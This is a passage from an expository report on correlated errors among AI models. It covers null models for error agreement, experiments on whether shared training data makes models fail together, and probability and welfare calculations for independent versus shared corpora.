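Two models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Under the simple baseline, two models with 80% accuracy would agree on correctness 68% of the time. If both always answer the same half of the questions correctly and each has an independent 60% chance on every other question, their accuracy is still 80%, but they agree 76% of the time.

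| Questions | Each model right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard half | 60% | 36% | 16% | 52% |
| All questions | 80% | 68% | 8% | 76% |
| Simple baseline | 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% |

The models agree on 76% of the questions, 8 percentage points more than the simple baseline predicts, and have an error consistency of 0.25. Models can agree this much without sharing a flaw. But both are wrong on 8% of the questions, twice what the baseline predicts, and someone using one model to check the other has to plan for that 8% whatever its cause. The null model matters when the aim is to find out whether the models share a cause of failure.

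Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline and reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its basic formula is

P(model *j* gets item *i* right) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*).

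Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is higher for easier items, and *aᵢ* is how much ability helps on that item. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. With *aᵢ* = 1, a model of average ability (*θⱼ* = 0) has an 84% chance of answering correctly when *dᵢ* = 1 and a 16% chance when *dᵢ* = −1. For a model with *θⱼ* = 1, the chances are 98% and 50%.

After fitting the formula, Jo and colleagues subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They calculated the correlation between two models' differences across all items. The correlation is positive if the models fail together more often than difficulty predicts. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline also accounts for tempting wrong options.

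Most pairs of models showed clear excess agreement under Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, or a version of the formula that left out difficulty. Adding difficulty to the formula substantially reduced the excess, which for some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found similar CAPA scores at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty did not explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Jo and colleagues instead asked how much of the agreement remains after allowing each item its own difficulty. Their result is a serious objection to treating the 60% figure as a measure of shared flaws.

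### When the sample contains only similar models

The difficulty baseline can hide shared failures because it estimates difficulty from the models under test. Suppose five models learned the same wrong drug dose from one website and all miss a question about it. If the sample contains only those five, the question looks very hard, and the baseline predicts that they will all fail. Adding 20 models that answer correctly makes the question look fairly easy, so the five failures stand out.

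Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 simple prediction models that estimate whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar predictions. When they analyzed only the forests, the excess correlation looked like noise. It appeared once they added other kinds of model, and then 25 artificial ones for which every item was equally difficult. Similarly, on HELM, OpenAI's models seemed unrelated until the sample included other companies' models.

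The small excess on HELM therefore has two possible explanations. The models may be independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes make questions look difficult. Jo and colleagues could not tell which is right. The evidence is clearer on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of developers. When the researchers estimated two abilities for each model instead of one, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real dependence among those models.

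Analysts could avoid the circularity by estimating difficulty from how often people miss each question. They would then have to choose which people to test, since a question that is hard for students may be easy for doctors.

### A null model can explain anything

Adding more detail to the null model does not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers from *m* models, some null model with at most 2*ᵐ* kinds of item makes the models look independent.

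For example, two models might each be right 80% of the time and always succeed and fail together. If we sort the items into those on which both are certain to succeed and those on which both are certain to fail, the results never vary within either group, so no correlation is left. The null model then fits perfectly, but only because the joint failures have been relabeled as difficult items.

A related theorem shows that the unexplained correlation between any two models shrinks toward zero as the null model becomes flexible enough to fit the data. This happened on both leaderboards as the researchers allowed for more separate abilities. The same effect appears in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data. When they measured each answer against that model's own average error on the question, repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, because the baseline already contained the errors the models shared.

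An analyst therefore can't choose a null model by how well it fits. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which kinds of agreement count as ordinary. A study of shared training data can reasonably allow for general ability, and for difficulty too if the sample is varied. A baseline that allows for model family or training source would remove the effect the study is meant to detect. If reasonable baselines give different results, the analyst should report all of them and look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did with the clusters.

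### What to report

A reader can use a reported error correlation only if the report states:

- the exact models and what is known about their developers, base models and training data
- the test items, how the analyst chose them, and any check of the answer key
- what counted as the same failure
- each model's accuracy, and for each pair, how often both were right, only one was right, both were wrong, and both gave the same wrong answer
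- the excess under at least two null models, one of which allows for difficulty
- the margin of error

The margin of error can be wide because accurate models have few errors to compare. If two models both get the same 40 of 500 questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 24 of them, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

Pairwise figures also can't show how often every model fails at once. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found real similarity between them, but they rarely all turned down the same person. A report on a group of models should therefore include how often they all fail together.

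Goel and colleagues want developers to publish each model's answer to every question alongside its overall score. Jo and colleagues could test a new baseline on hundreds of models in minutes on an ordinary processor because the leaderboards had already published the models' answers.

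## Finding out whether shared data is the cause

Shared training data is only one possible reason why two models make the same mistakes more often than a reasonable baseline predicts. The models may also share a design, a teacher model or post-training, or they may be describing the same world. Anyone thinking of paying for a second corpus needs to know which reason applies, because new web pages won't fix errors that come from a shared teacher model.

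### Five explanations

| Explanation | Models to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Common data | Same recipe, trained on the same documents or on separate ones | Models with the same documents share more errors |
| Common filters or teachers | Separate raw pages, with the same filter or teacher or with different ones | Models with the same filter or teacher share more errors |
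| Common architecture and training objective | Same corpus, with the same design and objective or with different ones | Models with the same design and objective share more errors |
| Common post-training | Base models from separate corpora, before and after identical post-training | Their errors become more alike |
| Common world | Models that differ in data, design and post-training | They agree on what is true, but not on falsehoods or arbitrary choices |

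To separate any two of the first four explanations, a researcher needs one pair of models that share only the first factor and another that share only the second. For example, models A and B might share only their training data, and A and C only their post-training. If A's errors look more like B's than like C's, data matters more than post-training.

The common-world explanation needs a different test, because nobody can train a model on data from a different world. If models agree because they learn about the same world, good models should agree on the boiling point of water, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on the same wrong date for a battle. If they do, the date probably came from text they were all trained on or from a shared teacher model.

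Surveys of existing models can't show whether shared data is the cause, because models that share data usually share other features too. Kim and colleagues found that models agree more on their errors if they have the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. The characteristics they examined explain between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement, depending on the dataset. But two models from one company usually also share much of their data, filters and post-training. Spiro names overlapping data, post-training and architecture as possible reasons for correlated forecasts, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives a similar list for models' legal judgments. Researchers have to train models themselves to distinguish between these possible causes.

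### Training on the same people or different people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis. It holds that if organizations use systems with shared components, such as training data, more people will get a bad result from every one of them. Their measure of this effect, homogenization, is

*H* = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates).

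Suppose two models each fail 10% of people. If their failures were independent, 1% of people would be failed by both models. If the actual figure is 3%, *H* is 3. A value of 1 means joint failure is no more common than it would be by chance.

The experiments used simple prediction models and records about people. With US census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. In one version, all the models trained on the same *n* people, and in the other, each trained on its own *n* people, drawn at random from the same dataset. The researchers repeated this with German credit records and data on law students, using four kinds of model and 25 runs per setting.

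Sharing the training data generally raised homogenization, but error rates were nearly identical with shared and separate data, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In several cases, though, models trained on separate data were at least as homogeneous. The effect was clearest with small training sets and faded as they grew, because large random samples from the same source are much alike. Splitting Common Crawl into two random halves might therefore do little to make models fail independently. Text from a different source might do more, but these experiments didn't test that.

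### Building on the same foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues also tested shared foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They expected models built on a common foundation to fail together more than models trained from scratch, but found the opposite when the task was to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, and those built on CLIP, which connects images with text, were less so.

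The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of one small photo collection, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the others from doing the same. If so, the result fits the common-data explanation after all, but they made this guess after seeing the outcome.

How developers adapted the foundation model also mattered. For both images and text, training only a small classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model gave more homogeneous results than adjusting all its weights. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave results about as homogeneous as adjusting all of them. How much two systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

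### Varying the overlap step by step

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data the models shared, in steps from none to all. They measured how similar the models' internal representations were, rather than which errors the models made. A representation is the list of numbers a model turns an input into. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), reaches 1 when two models arrange the same set of inputs in the same pattern.

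They ran three kinds of experiment:

- To vary the data, they changed the share of training examples that two models had in common. They did this for image classifiers, an image generator, and small text models trained on Shakespeare or children's stories.
- To vary the task, they used pictures that each contained a colored shape and a digit. At first one model named the shape and the other named the digit. The researchers then made the two sets of labels more alike without changing the pictures.
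- To vary both together, they changed how many image categories or text collections the two models shared.

CKA generally rose with overlap in all three. The researchers measured the strength of each relationship with mutual information, which is how much knowing the overlap helps predict CKA. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 for both together.

These figures measure how closely similarity followed the overlap, not how much it increased. They also come from different models and datasets, and the task figure is based on a single type of image classifier, so they are weak evidence that task matters more than data. On two of the image datasets, the trend was reversed for familiar kinds of images, and models with fewer categories in common had more similar representations.

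The text models were tiny by current standards and could read only 256 tokens at a time. Every comparison was between models with the same architecture. Li, Vu and colleagues say these limits prevent them from drawing conclusions about commercial models. Similar representations are also weak evidence of shared errors, since two models can group drug names in the same way even if only one of them has learned a wrong dose.

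An older study, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), did measure errors, but varied the training method. It compared models with accuracies between 74% and 78% and found that their errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged. Different training methods, not only different data, can therefore make models fail more independently.

### Favorite answers before post-training

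With language models, researchers can also check when in training the similarity appears. After each stage of post-training, Fortier and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For most requests, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7, and later stages raised it only a little.

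A similarity score just above 0.7 doesn't show that a model is repeating one idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the same software to compare answers that gave different ideas in response to one request. The median similarity between those answers was still 0.70 to 0.72.

Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more convincing because they count the actual comparisons. The team trained the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they planned to test. The model still clearly favored certain metaphors for four of the five topics, which suggests that the preferences came from pretraining.

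The researchers then added one example for each topic. When the example used the model's existing favorite comparison, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of its answers. The sixth most common comparison reached only 1% to 12% when the example used it instead. The model did not adopt implausible comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, but it did adopt one about time after the example was repeated five to seven times. Instruction tuning can therefore create new favorites, though it strengthens existing ones much more easily.

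Base models, which have had no post-training, also showed strong favorites. The researchers gave three of them the words "Sure! Happy to help." followed by an unfinished metaphor to complete.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
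| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Repetition is easier to find on the topic of time, which Schaeffer and colleagues found to be among the least varied of 12 topics. But base models from three developers had the same most common answer for doubt, and likewise for language, so shared post-training can't be the whole explanation.

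Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may arise from the objectives used to train language models. In a preliminary analysis, the frequency of a comparison in pretraining text did not by itself predict the favorites. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the common-data explanation, because they also say they did not directly analyze the pretraining corpora.

The training objective can't be the whole explanation either. All three base models learned to predict the next token, yet each had a different favorite metaphor for nostalgia. The objective may push a model toward having a favorite, but whether that favorite is a ghost or a blanket probably depends on the model's training text or on chance. Olmo 3's corpus is public, so a researcher could count its metaphors for time, remove those that compare time to a thief, and train a small model on the remaining text.

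### The case against post-training

Many researchers put more of the blame on post-training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that they have most consistently identified post-training as the main reason models' outputs become less varied.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide some of the best evidence in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

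| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in instruction tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

(Changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Preference training teaches a model to favor the better of two answers.)

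Two teacher models wrote the examples for the Think version's instruction tuning, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Pretraining data can't explain the differences in the table because every version had the same base. Think and Instruct aren't independent, however, because Instruct began as a copy of Think taken after Think's first stage. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. On one programming test, only 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues excluded incorrect answers.

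These results are compatible with Fortier and colleagues'. Pretraining may supply a model's favorite answers, while post-training determines how strongly the model sticks to them. But both studies mainly measured variety within one model. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, neither has any variety, yet the two never agree. Evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers therefore doesn't show that it makes different models fail together. To test that, researchers would have to measure how often different models make the same errors before and after post-training.

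### A common world

Models might also become alike because they all model the same reality. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. If the hypothesis is right, two good corpora with no pages in common could still produce similar models.

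*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute over the evidence that models converge. Huh and colleagues found that stronger models agree more about which items are most similar to one another, but found only a very weak trend with CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of items. Two later papers found that the evidence for convergence weakens under more demanding tests.

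Shang and colleagues measured directions instead. They rotated one model's representations to fit another's as well as possible, then checked whether the step from "cat" to "dog" pointed the same way in both. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction. Across 44 models, the average score for concepts like these was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models, and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Untrained networks scored near zero, so architecture alone doesn't produce this similarity.

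The score of 0.49 is fair evidence for a common world, since photographs and text have little direct overlap as training data. Shang and colleagues also report that the choice of dataset made little difference among vision models with the same training objective. But the language models, which are the most likely to share documents, had the highest scores. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping sources, including Common Crawl, and that completely independent data is unattainable at this scale. They write that separating shared data from shared world structure "remains an open question".

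A common world is the least troubling of the five explanations for why models agree, because it accounts for agreement on things that are true. An experiment on common failure should therefore concentrate on the questions models get wrong.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would train models with one recipe on disjoint corpora, use several random seeds for each corpus, and compare the models' errors. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.) Several projects come close:

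- *DataDecide* (2025) compares the differences in score between corpora with the random variation between seeds. According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), the project released models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes of up to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Someone would first have to check how much the corpora overlap, and should leave out the 750-million-parameter models, whose last released checkpoint is only about 41% of the way through training.
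- *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used the 25 DataDecide recipes and found, by its best estimates, that models with the same recipe had more similar failures than models with different ones.
- *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined ten seeds on one corpus and 25 corpora with one seed each. The two sets of models differ in size and design, so they don't allow a clean comparison between the effect of the seed and the effect of the corpus.
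- *Double Trouble* (2026) has the kind of controls the experiment needs. It trained 310-million-parameter models on either the same English documents or separate ones, and matched the amount of training. But its subject was the effect of adding a second language.

A fuller experiment could have five steps:

1. Build four corpora of equal size with no websites in common, two from Common Crawl and two from other sources. Remove near-copies across all four, use the same filter, and match the mix of subjects as closely as possible.
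2. Add a few hundred harmless invented facts, some to one corpus and some to all four. No model can learn these from the real world, so they show whether the test can detect an error that comes from shared data.
3. Train five models on each corpus with the same design and settings but different seeds.
4. Give all 20 models the same questions, and record how often each pair is wrong together and how often they give the same wrong answer.
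5. Give every model identical post-training and repeat the test.

Based on the costs in DataComp-LM, pretraining all 20 models would cost about $9,600 if each had 1.4 billion parameters, or $148,000 if each had 6.9 billion. The invented results below show how to interpret the outcome if every model gets 30% of the questions wrong.

| Pair of models | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9% |
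| One trained on Common Crawl, one on another source | 18% |
| Both trained on Common Crawl, but on different websites | 20% |
| Same corpus, different seeds | 23% |

In this example, training on the same documents raises the joint failure rate by three percentage points, and drawing on the same archive raises it by two. The other nine points above chance have other causes, such as difficult questions, the common design or the common filter. A developer who switched to a completely separate source would remove about a third of the joint failure above chance. The choice of baseline matters less here than in a survey of existing models, because every pair answers the same questions and the models are about equally accurate.

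Twenty models make 190 pairs, but those pairs involve only four corpora, so the margin of error could be wide. Any extra money would probably be better spent on more corpora than on more seeds. Researchers should also run the experiment with different amounts of training data, since the effect of sharing faded in Bommasani and colleagues' larger samples. If the differences between the rows also shrink after identical post-training, separate pretraining data will protect users less than tests of the base models would indicate.

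## Calculating what independent data is worth

Even if a developer knew exactly how often shared data makes models fail together, the value of independent data would depend on how many models have to fail before anyone is harmed.

If a hospital uses one model to check another, a wrong dose reaches the patient only when both models miss it. A creditworthy person who applies to three banks goes without a loan only if all three refuse. The relevant figure in these cases is the all-fail probability, the chance that every model in a group fails on a case. If three companies each run a model that could leak customers' passwords, one failure is enough to do damage, so the relevant figure is the any-fail probability, the chance that at least one model fails. If each model's failure rate stays the same, correlation between failures raises the all-fail probability and lowers the any-fail probability.

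### The numbers for three models

Suppose a flaw such as a wrong drug dose can get into a corpus, and every model trained on that corpus learns it. Three developers might get their data in any of these ways (the probabilities are only illustrative):

- **Independent corpora.** Each corpus has a separate chance *p* = 10% of containing the flaw.
- **One shared corpus.** All three developers use a well-audited corpus with a chance *s* = 2% of containing it.
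- **A common filter or teacher.** The corpora look separate, but there is a chance *c* = 5% that a shared component puts the flaw into all three. Each corpus still has a 10% chance overall.

If the corpora are independent, the probability that all three models fail is *p*³ = 0.1%, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 27.1%. If the models share one corpus, they all fail or none do, so both probabilities are 2%.

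For the common filter, we first need the chance *r* that a corpus picks up the flaw in some other way when the filter has not caused it. Since *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*,

*r* = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 5.3%.

Then

all-fail = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*³ = 5.0%

any-fail = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)³ = 19.2%.

| Source of the data | All three fail | Two or more fail | At least one fails | Average number that fail |
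|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent corpora | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% | 0.30 |
| One shared corpus | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.06 |
| Common filter or teacher | 5.0% | 5.8% | 19.2% | 0.30 |

The shared corpus is 20 times as likely as the independent corpora to make all three models fail, even though it is five times cleaner. But if the models decide by majority vote, the shared corpus does slightly better, with a failure rate of 2.0% compared with 2.8% for the independent corpora. The common filter is worse than the shared corpus on every measure. A customer who saw three corpora with different names might assume that the probability of all three models failing is 0.1%, when the true figure is 50 times higher.

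### Changing the inputs

The all-fail probability is very sensitive to small common causes. In the next table, each corpus still has a 10% chance of containing the flaw, and only *c* changes.

| Chance that a common component causes the flaw | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 27.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

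A common cause with a one-in-a-thousand chance doubles the all-fail probability. Once that chance, *c*, reaches about 2%, the shared corpus is better on both measures. Adding models doesn't help much. With ten independent corpora, the all-fail probability would be one in ten billion, but if a common filter had a 5% chance of making every model fail, the probability would still be 5%.

Independence is also worth less if the separate corpora are poor. If each of three independent corpora has more than a 27% chance of containing the flaw, the chance that all three contain it is above 2%. For two corpora, the threshold is 14%. A small team that lacks the resources to check its own data could therefore make users less safe by leaving a well-audited shared corpus, even if its mistakes are independent of everyone else's.

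Suppose a failure of all three models costs $10 million and any other outcome costs nothing. Replacing the common filter with independent ones lowers the probability that all three fail from 5.0% to 0.1%, which reduces the expected loss by about $490,000. If any single failure instead causes the full $10 million loss, the same change raises the expected loss by about $790,000.

Often both kinds of failure matter. If one failure costs *A*, and all three failing adds a further cost *B*, then

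expected loss = *A* × any-fail + *B* × all-fail.

With the figures above, independent corpora are better than the shared one only if *B* is more than about 13 times *A*. That may be true for a hospital's last check on a prescription, but probably not for three companies' customer service chatbots.

### When failing together is safer

Some people apply the any-fail argument to catastrophic risks from AI. Suppose four laboratories are building powerful systems, and each possible approach has a 5% chance of being catastrophically dangerous. If all four take the same approach, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If they take four independent approaches, it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Building similar systems also makes safety research easier, since researchers have only one type to study. On this view, it is good that the leading companies train similar models on similar text, and secrecy is a drawback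 because it may lead them to diverge.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster. If the other laboratories' systems could detect and stop it, a disaster would require all four systems to be dangerous at once. The chance of that is 5% with a common approach and about 0.0006% with independent ones. The argument also assumes that the common approach is no more dangerous than the alternatives, but companies may have chosen it because it was cheap or effective rather than safe.

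### Programs that failed together

The 0.1% figure holds only if the models fail independently, and software engineers have tested a similar assumption since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, written by students at two universities who were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

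Twenty-three of the programs were each right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson attributed the faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. They cautioned that the experiment covered one small problem and did not show that N-version programming is useless.

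In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models, running in five coding tools, to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 versions passed the initial tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in most of the coding tools.

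Voting still helped. A single version failed 387 times on average, while groups of three averaged 131 failures. This comparison overstates the benefit, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would be about 173. The worst group of three failed 419 times, since voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

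These experiments are good evidence that people and models can fail together even when they work separately, but they don't show that shared training data is the cause. The students had no common training corpus of the kind language models have, and some parts of the task were hard. Separate corpora may therefore reduce joint failures, but not to the level expected if failures were independent.

Developers also can't easily test for very low all-fail probabilities. By the same rule as for reading a sample of documents, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is no more than 0.1% takes about 3,000 representative cases without a joint failure, and showing that it is no more than one in a million takes about 3 million. At NASA, Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify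 assuming independence where software has to be extremely reliable. A claim that two models almost never fail together usually rests on an assumption about how their developers made them.

### Similar code on Kaggle

Programming competitions on the website Kaggle provide some evidence about similarity and failure outside the laboratory. Entrants compete to build the best prediction model. They see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, but their final ranking depends on a hidden part. If many entrants have fitted their models too closely to the visible part, their scores fall together at the end.

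In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared 129 competitions and found larger drops where the published code was more alike. Burtch measured the drops only among teams that had not published code, so no entry counted toward both measures. Severe drops were about twice as common in the competitions with the most similar code, but in a typical competition similarity made no clear difference. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people could go a long time without noticing the harm from similarity, since it would show up mainly in occasional bad cases.

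This is weak evidence about training data, because it concerns the similarity of entrants' code, not of the text that models learned from. Burtch compared different competitions rather than changing the similarity within one, and some tasks may both encourage similar code and make overfitting easier. Most of the variation was between contests rather than over time, so the spread of AI assistants can't explain the result. Burtch found that code had become more alike in details such as variable names since ChatGPT's release, but found no such change in the methods entrants used.

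### What another sample buys

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out mathematically when more data makes joint failure less likely. They consider models that answer yes or no, such as whether to approve a loan. Let *q* be the chance that a model trained on a random sample gets a particular applicant wrong. If developers train *t* models on *t* independent samples, the chance that all of them get that applicant wrong is

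*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *qᵗ*.

With *q* = 20%, three independent samples bring the joint error down to 0.8%.

Developers with only one sample can instead train several times with different random seeds. Whether this helps depends on where the error comes from. Suppose *q* is again 20% and they train five models on one sample:

- If one sample in five is misleading about this applicant, and every model trained on such a sample gets the applicant wrong, the joint error stays at 20%.
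- If one seed in five leads to the wrong answer whatever the sample, the joint error falls to 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

Cohen and colleagues also give a guarantee for reruns on one sample. It applies if training with the same seed on two fresh samples would give this applicant the same answer with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. If *q* is also below one half, *k* reruns with new seeds have a joint error of at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)*ᵏ* on at least a fraction 1 − √*ρ* of samples. For example, if *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 1%, three reruns have a joint error of at most 0.8% on at least 90% of samples. But making training this stable can require much more data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on its own part of the data unless developers need the stability for another reason.

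No number of seeds can make up for missing information. Suppose a group of well-qualified applicants makes up a share *p* of the population, and nothing in the rest of the data shows that they are qualified. If a sample of *n* people contains nobody from the group, every model trained on it may reject them all. With *t* times as much data, the chance of missing the group is

(1 − *p*)*ᵗⁿ*.

If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of including no one from that group. Doubling the sample lowers the chance to 0.25%, and tripling it lowers it to about 0.01%.

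Cohen and colleagues use this idea to prove a lower bound. To push the joint error on a particular case below *γ*, developers may need to multiply their data by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/*γ*). The proof uses a single "yes" case hidden among many "no" cases. If the sample leaves it out, a model can't distinguish it from the other unseen cases. An accurate model can't answer "yes" to many of them, because most of those answers would be wrong. So even *k* models together will probably miss the hidden case.

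Because of the logarithm, a much stricter target takes only moderately more data. Making the target 100 times stricter, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles log(1/*γ*). In the example of the missing group, each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more people. Extra data is useless, however, if the source never includes the group, as when developers keep crawling the same websites and none of them has the relevant pages. In that case *p* is zero, and the chance of missing the group stays at 100% however many samples developers take.

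Sharing a base model also limits the benefit of separate data. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 2% error rate on some case after further training, and the other half to 18%, for an average of 10%. If three developers choose their base models independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If they share one, the chance is the average of 0.02³ and 0.18³, or about 0.3%, even if each uses separate data for the later training.

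The theory assumes random samples from one population and yes-or-no answers, so these formulas can't predict the failure rate of a language model trained on web text. They are more useful for deciding what to change, since new seeds, more of the same data and data from a new source fix different problems.

### When a better ranking leads to worse hires

So far, a cleaner shared corpus has always reduced the average number of failures. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that when firms compete, a more accurate shared tool can make the overall result worse, even if nothing unusual goes wrong.

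In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate one available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the people they hire.

The example below has three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. It uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one, so a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the shared ranking 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

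| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| The shared ranking | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.9 each, when they would have had 124.1 with their own rankings. They do worse because they no longer have two independent rankings of the candidates. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. Both miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the shared ranking, compared with 11.6% when each firm makes its own.

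The loss in this example is tiny. If the shared ranking were slightly more accurate, with a factor of 2.25, both firms would gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model there is always some shared ranking, more accurate than the firms' own, that firms would adopt even though it leaves them collectively worse off. The loss was about 0.2% in one of their examples and 4% in another. With other kinds of ranking error, sharing makes no difference or even helps, so the result shows only that sharing can cause a loss.

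Later work suggests the damage is limited. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that welfare can improve greatly if firms take their competitors into account instead of simply following the ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

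In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question some of the criticism of monoculture. They point out that models of separate algorithms often assume independent errors, which is unrealistic when the algorithms learn from overlapping data. They also report that if firms are free to choose their rankings, the best possible welfare is at most twice what the market achieves. In their simulations, pooling every firm's separate estimates into one shared score produced the best hires. Separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. So a shared system can benefit from independent information if it combines it before making a decision, though collecting that information may cost as much as building the separate systems.

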